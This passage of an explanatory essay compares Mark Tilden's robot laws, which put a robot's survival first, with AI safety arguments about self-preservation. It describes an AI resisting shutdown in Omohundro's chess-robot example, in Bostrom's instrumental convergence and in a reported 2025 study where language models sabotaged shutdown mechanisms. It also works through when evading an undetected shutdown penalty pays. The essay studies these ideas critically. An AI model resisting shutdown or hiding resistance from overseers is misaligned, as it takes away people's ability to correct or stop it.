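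With later toys, he made the conversion a routine part of the design. He told Pransky that he built a working analog prototype, his engineers recorded its movements into cheap digital sequencers, and the toy played them back. The toy lost some of the prototype's ability to adapt. It usually lost the ability to learn too, because buyers wanted "predictability out of the box, not variations in mood or personality". Tilden found this odd, since people like some randomness in dogs and goldfish. But the analog robots also needed too much individual tuning for a factory to make millions that behaved alike.

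Robosapien was efficient enough to walk for more than 20 hours on ordinary alkaline batteries, but a person had to replace them. It did not look for a power source, or for a better one. Its 2005 successor took orders from its owner through a multi-function remote control. Tilden's best-selling robots therefore hardly followed his second and third laws, and came closer to following Asimov's law of obedience.

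By the time he spoke to Pransky, Tilden was recommending a "horse-and-rider approach". An analog body, the horse, handles balance and movement, so the digital brain that rides it can be simpler, and a software crash won't wreck the hardware. This was less of a retreat than it may sound, because the 1995 notes had already suggested using nervous networks as a "buffer" between other controllers and the world, and the 1996 report allowed a processor to steer the body.

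The arrangement could include both sets of laws, with Tilden's in the horse and some version of Asimov's in the rider. Tilden doesn't appear to have proposed this, though he told Robohub in 2012 that a useful robot had to work "in conjunction with you", and safety was among the requirements they discussed. The arrangement would also bring back the problem in "Runaround". If the rider orders the robot into danger to help someone and the horse shies away, the designer has to decide which of them wins, and under Tilden's "at all costs" it would be the horse.

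## What do the laws have to do with self-preservation in AI?

Tilden asked builders to put a robot's survival first. Fifteen years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that capable AI systems might protect themselves even if nobody designed them to. The two ideas look alike, but hardly anyone seems to have compared them. Nobody working on AI safety appears to have used Tilden's laws in an argument, and people who write about self-preservation in machines usually start from Asimov or Grey Walter.

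### Who cites the laws?

The clearest scholarly use of the laws is in Freitas and Merkle's book on self-replicating machines. They used the 1995 version to distinguish machines that last from machines that copy themselves, and noted that Tilden and Hasslacher's designs would need several more capabilities to copy themselves. They treated the laws as a specification for durable hardware and did not ask whether such a machine would resist its owners.

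In *Development of a course based on BEAM robots to enhance STEM learning*, Boya-Lara, Saavedra and colleagues (2022) cite Tilden for the broader idea of robots built to preserve themselves. They ran a course for engineering students in Panama and argued that robotics teaching concentrates on programming and neglects circuits, motors and bodies, and that a robot with no program was a good way to correct this.

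Some work on ideas similar to Tilden's does not cite him. Tucker (2014), in *Models of robotic feeding, choice, and the survival mechanism*, described a robot that looks for a charger when its battery runs low. It keeps a score for each way of finding power, such as following an infrared signal or a track, and tries the best-scoring way first. If that fails, it halves the score. Tucker also proposed a circuit that would make the robot's survival depend on these choices, since a robot that chose badly would switch off and could lose its memory. This is close to Tilden's second law, but Tucker took the idea from Walter and does not cite Tilden. The robot would also follow the third law poorly, because Tucker expected it to show "laziness" and settle for whichever source took the least effort.

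Writers on robot ethics have had less reason to cite Tilden, whose laws contain no rule for protecting people. Robohub interviewed him in 2012, but its *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* goes straight from Asimov's laws to three that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to be able to protect themselves, provided they could still hand over control smoothly. Robert Fisher's *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* also starts from Asimov. It proposes that an AI should weigh damage to its own mind against harm to people and society, and value its body much less than its mind. Fisher does not mention Tilden, although he wanted to avoid exactly the kind of unlimited self-protection that Tilden's "at all costs" requires. In *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*, Clarke (2025) responded to a mailing-list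 discussion about reports of AI models resisting shutdown. He replied with his own extension of Asimov's laws, in which self-protection gives way to every higher law.

Wikipedia may have done more than any of these works to spread Tilden's laws, though its editors doubted that the laws deserved an article. A first-time contributor created one in 2006, reasoning that Asimov's laws had their own. Somebody soon marked it "non-notable". On its discussion page, *Talk:Tilden's Laws of Robotics*, one editor advised the newcomer to "dredge up some legitimate references". In October 2016 another wrote that "only Tilden and his mother" knew the laws and recommended removing the article. Editors merged it into a more general article, "Laws of robotics", on 19 December 2016.

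The discussion also helps date the change from "a power source" to "its own power source", because a reader's parody of the laws from November 2007, which replaced "robot" with "human being", already has the altered wording. The closest the discussion came to dangerous AI was a 2008 question about whether the robots in the *Matrix* films were following Tilden's laws instead of Asimov's.

### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

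Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems, whatever their purpose, would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals and gather resources. One of his examples was a robot built only to play chess. Suppose such a robot wins 80 percent of the games it plays, and there is a 50 percent chance that its owner will switch it off before the next one. Its chance of winning that game is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, but disabling the switch would raise it to 80 percent.

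Disabling the switch would be worthwhile even if the effort distracted the robot so much that it won only 60 percent of its games. But if the chance of a shutdown were just 10 percent, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone, which would give it a 72 percent chance of winning. The robot likewise has a reason to take computing power from other machines if having more would raise its winning rate from 80 to 90 percent.

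To resist being shut down, the robot needs a goal that lies in the future, the ability to predict that a shutdown would interfere with that goal, and some way to prevent the shutdown. It doesn't have to value its own existence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea "instrumental convergence", meaning that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He claimed only that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would still care about it "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for such goals, because most people have good reasons to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

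Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the part about resources into mathematics. They divided the world into regions and gave an agent a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for its goal:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i. The agent chooses the feasible plan that leads to the final state with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ stays the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that may temporarily use some resources but returns them and produces extra, as when solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if a plan leaves alone a region the agent is indifferent to, adding a cheap lunch there never makes the outcome worse, as long as it uses only resources the plan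 can spare. If the extra resources allow a better action somewhere else, the outcome improves.

Such an agent would therefore have no reason to leave inhabited places undisturbed unless its goal valued what happened there. This part of the argument fits Tilden's laws most closely, because they too assign no value to people. But the proof doesn't show that anyone will build such an agent. It assumes an agent that always finds the best plan and a world that divides neatly into regions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares said that the theorems were not difficult. Their model is more useful for showing what the argument assumes than as evidence about real machines.

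### Survival as an end and as a means

Tilden's first law matches the self-protection in Omohundro's argument, and his second and third match the gathering of resources, although the only resource they cover is a power source. None of his laws requires a robot to protect its goals from change, which Bostrom considered in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself might have little reason to preserve any one copy if the others would pursue the same goal. A BEAM robot has only one body, and its builder fixes its tendencies when wiring it.

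The main difference is that Tilden made survival the final goal, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom derived it as an instrumental goal of agents with other final goals. The two kinds of agent could behave identically for a long time before their behavior diverged. The chess robot would destroy itself if that guaranteed a win, and it would have no reason to keep running after its last game. A robot that followed Tilden's first law would keep running in both cases.

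Tilden's second and third laws, which concern power, are means to the first, which is survival. A machine that could plan would need only the first law, since it could work out that surviving requires power and that a better source might help. Tilden had to provide for all three because his robots could not plan. He said in 1997 that they relied on "chaotic reaction, not predictive forward modeling".

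Tilden's robots cannot settle whether Omohundro and Bostrom were right. To support their argument, a machine would have to be given some other goal and then start protecting itself because that helped it reach the goal. Tilden designed his robots to survive, so their survival showed only that the design worked. The robots don't count against the argument either. Anyone could pick up Walkman and remove its battery, but Walkman could not foresee this, and Bostrom expected agents to recognise instrumental reasons more reliably as they became more intelligent.

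Household robots don't provide a test either. Fisher describes a vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger, but the designers, rather than the machine, worked out that it should.

### Does the argument mistake machines for animals?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* that people expect machines to cling to life because, until recently, the only goal-directed agents they knew were products of natural selection. Evolution gives animals goals that persist across situations, and staying alive comes before nearly all of them. A chess program's goal is confined to one game, or even one move, and no chess engine resists when somebody unplugs it just before checkmate. Boudry expects designers to keep AI goals similarly limited, with instructions that apply only while the system is running and that people can always change.

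Boudry says designers should reject Asimov's Third Law because an AI should be indifferent to being shut down by authorised people. He doesn't discuss Tilden, but his objection would apply even more strongly to Tilden's first law, which is unconditional. Tilden wanted to start with a wild robot and tame it, whereas Boudry thinks developers already breed AI systems for obedience and worries about some of them "going feral" if they escape and copy themselves.

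Boudry allows that robots competing to survive and reproduce without human supervision could become dangerous. Tilden had planned a milder version of this in 1993, when he wrote of putting groups of robots under stress and developing "new generations of survivor automata". People would still have chosen which designs to copy, but based on how well they survived. On Boudry's account, a survival drive in those robots would not be surprising, and we could infer little from it about an AI that developers had selected for being helpful.

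Some warnings about AI do rely on evolution in the way Boudry describes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, citing four billion years of evolution, told an audience at Davos that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. He added that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". Boudry's objection works well against Harari's claim but less well against Bostrom, who opened his paper by warning readers not to attribute human motives to machines. Bostrom's argument applies to any agent that can recognize that being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal, even if it has no fear of death or survival instinct. A chess engine can't recognize this because it only calculates what happens on the board.

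That leaves a narrower disagreement about whether developers can give a capable AI a goal that doesn't create this incentive. Boudry suggests a rule under which any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero. In the chess example, a robot that disabled the switch would then score zero, compared with 40 percent for doing nothing, so it would leave the switch alone. But the rule works only if resistance is likely enough to be detected. If it went unnoticed 60 percent of the time, disabling the switch would be worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, and the incentive would return. A reader who replied to Boudry at Human Progress also objected that the aims a system acquires in training may differ from the reward its designers specified. Boudry is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to survive, but his solution assumes more control over the system's goals than developers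 may have.

Another reader was much closer to Tilden, arguing that a machine exploring the real world on its own would have to protect itself or it would break. Boudry's counterexample was a drone told to find a target and blow itself up. The reader answered that even the drone has to avoid crashing on the way. They were partly talking about different things, since a robot can avoid falling off a table and still let its owner switch it off. Tilden's "at all costs" doesn't distinguish between avoiding damage and resisting shutdown. The distinction hardly matters for a solar robot without a processor, but it would matter a great deal for a machine that understood what a switch was for.

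According to an abstract quoted in the same discussion at Human Progress, Palisade Research found in 2025 that several leading language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in some cases even after explicit instructions not to interfere. Boudry considers this role-play, because small changes in the instructions greatly affected how often it happened. His critics reply that a model can resist a shutdown without any lasting wish to survive. The experimenters had given the models a task to complete, not a law about survival, so the dispute concerns Omohundro's kind of self-preservation and not Tilden's.
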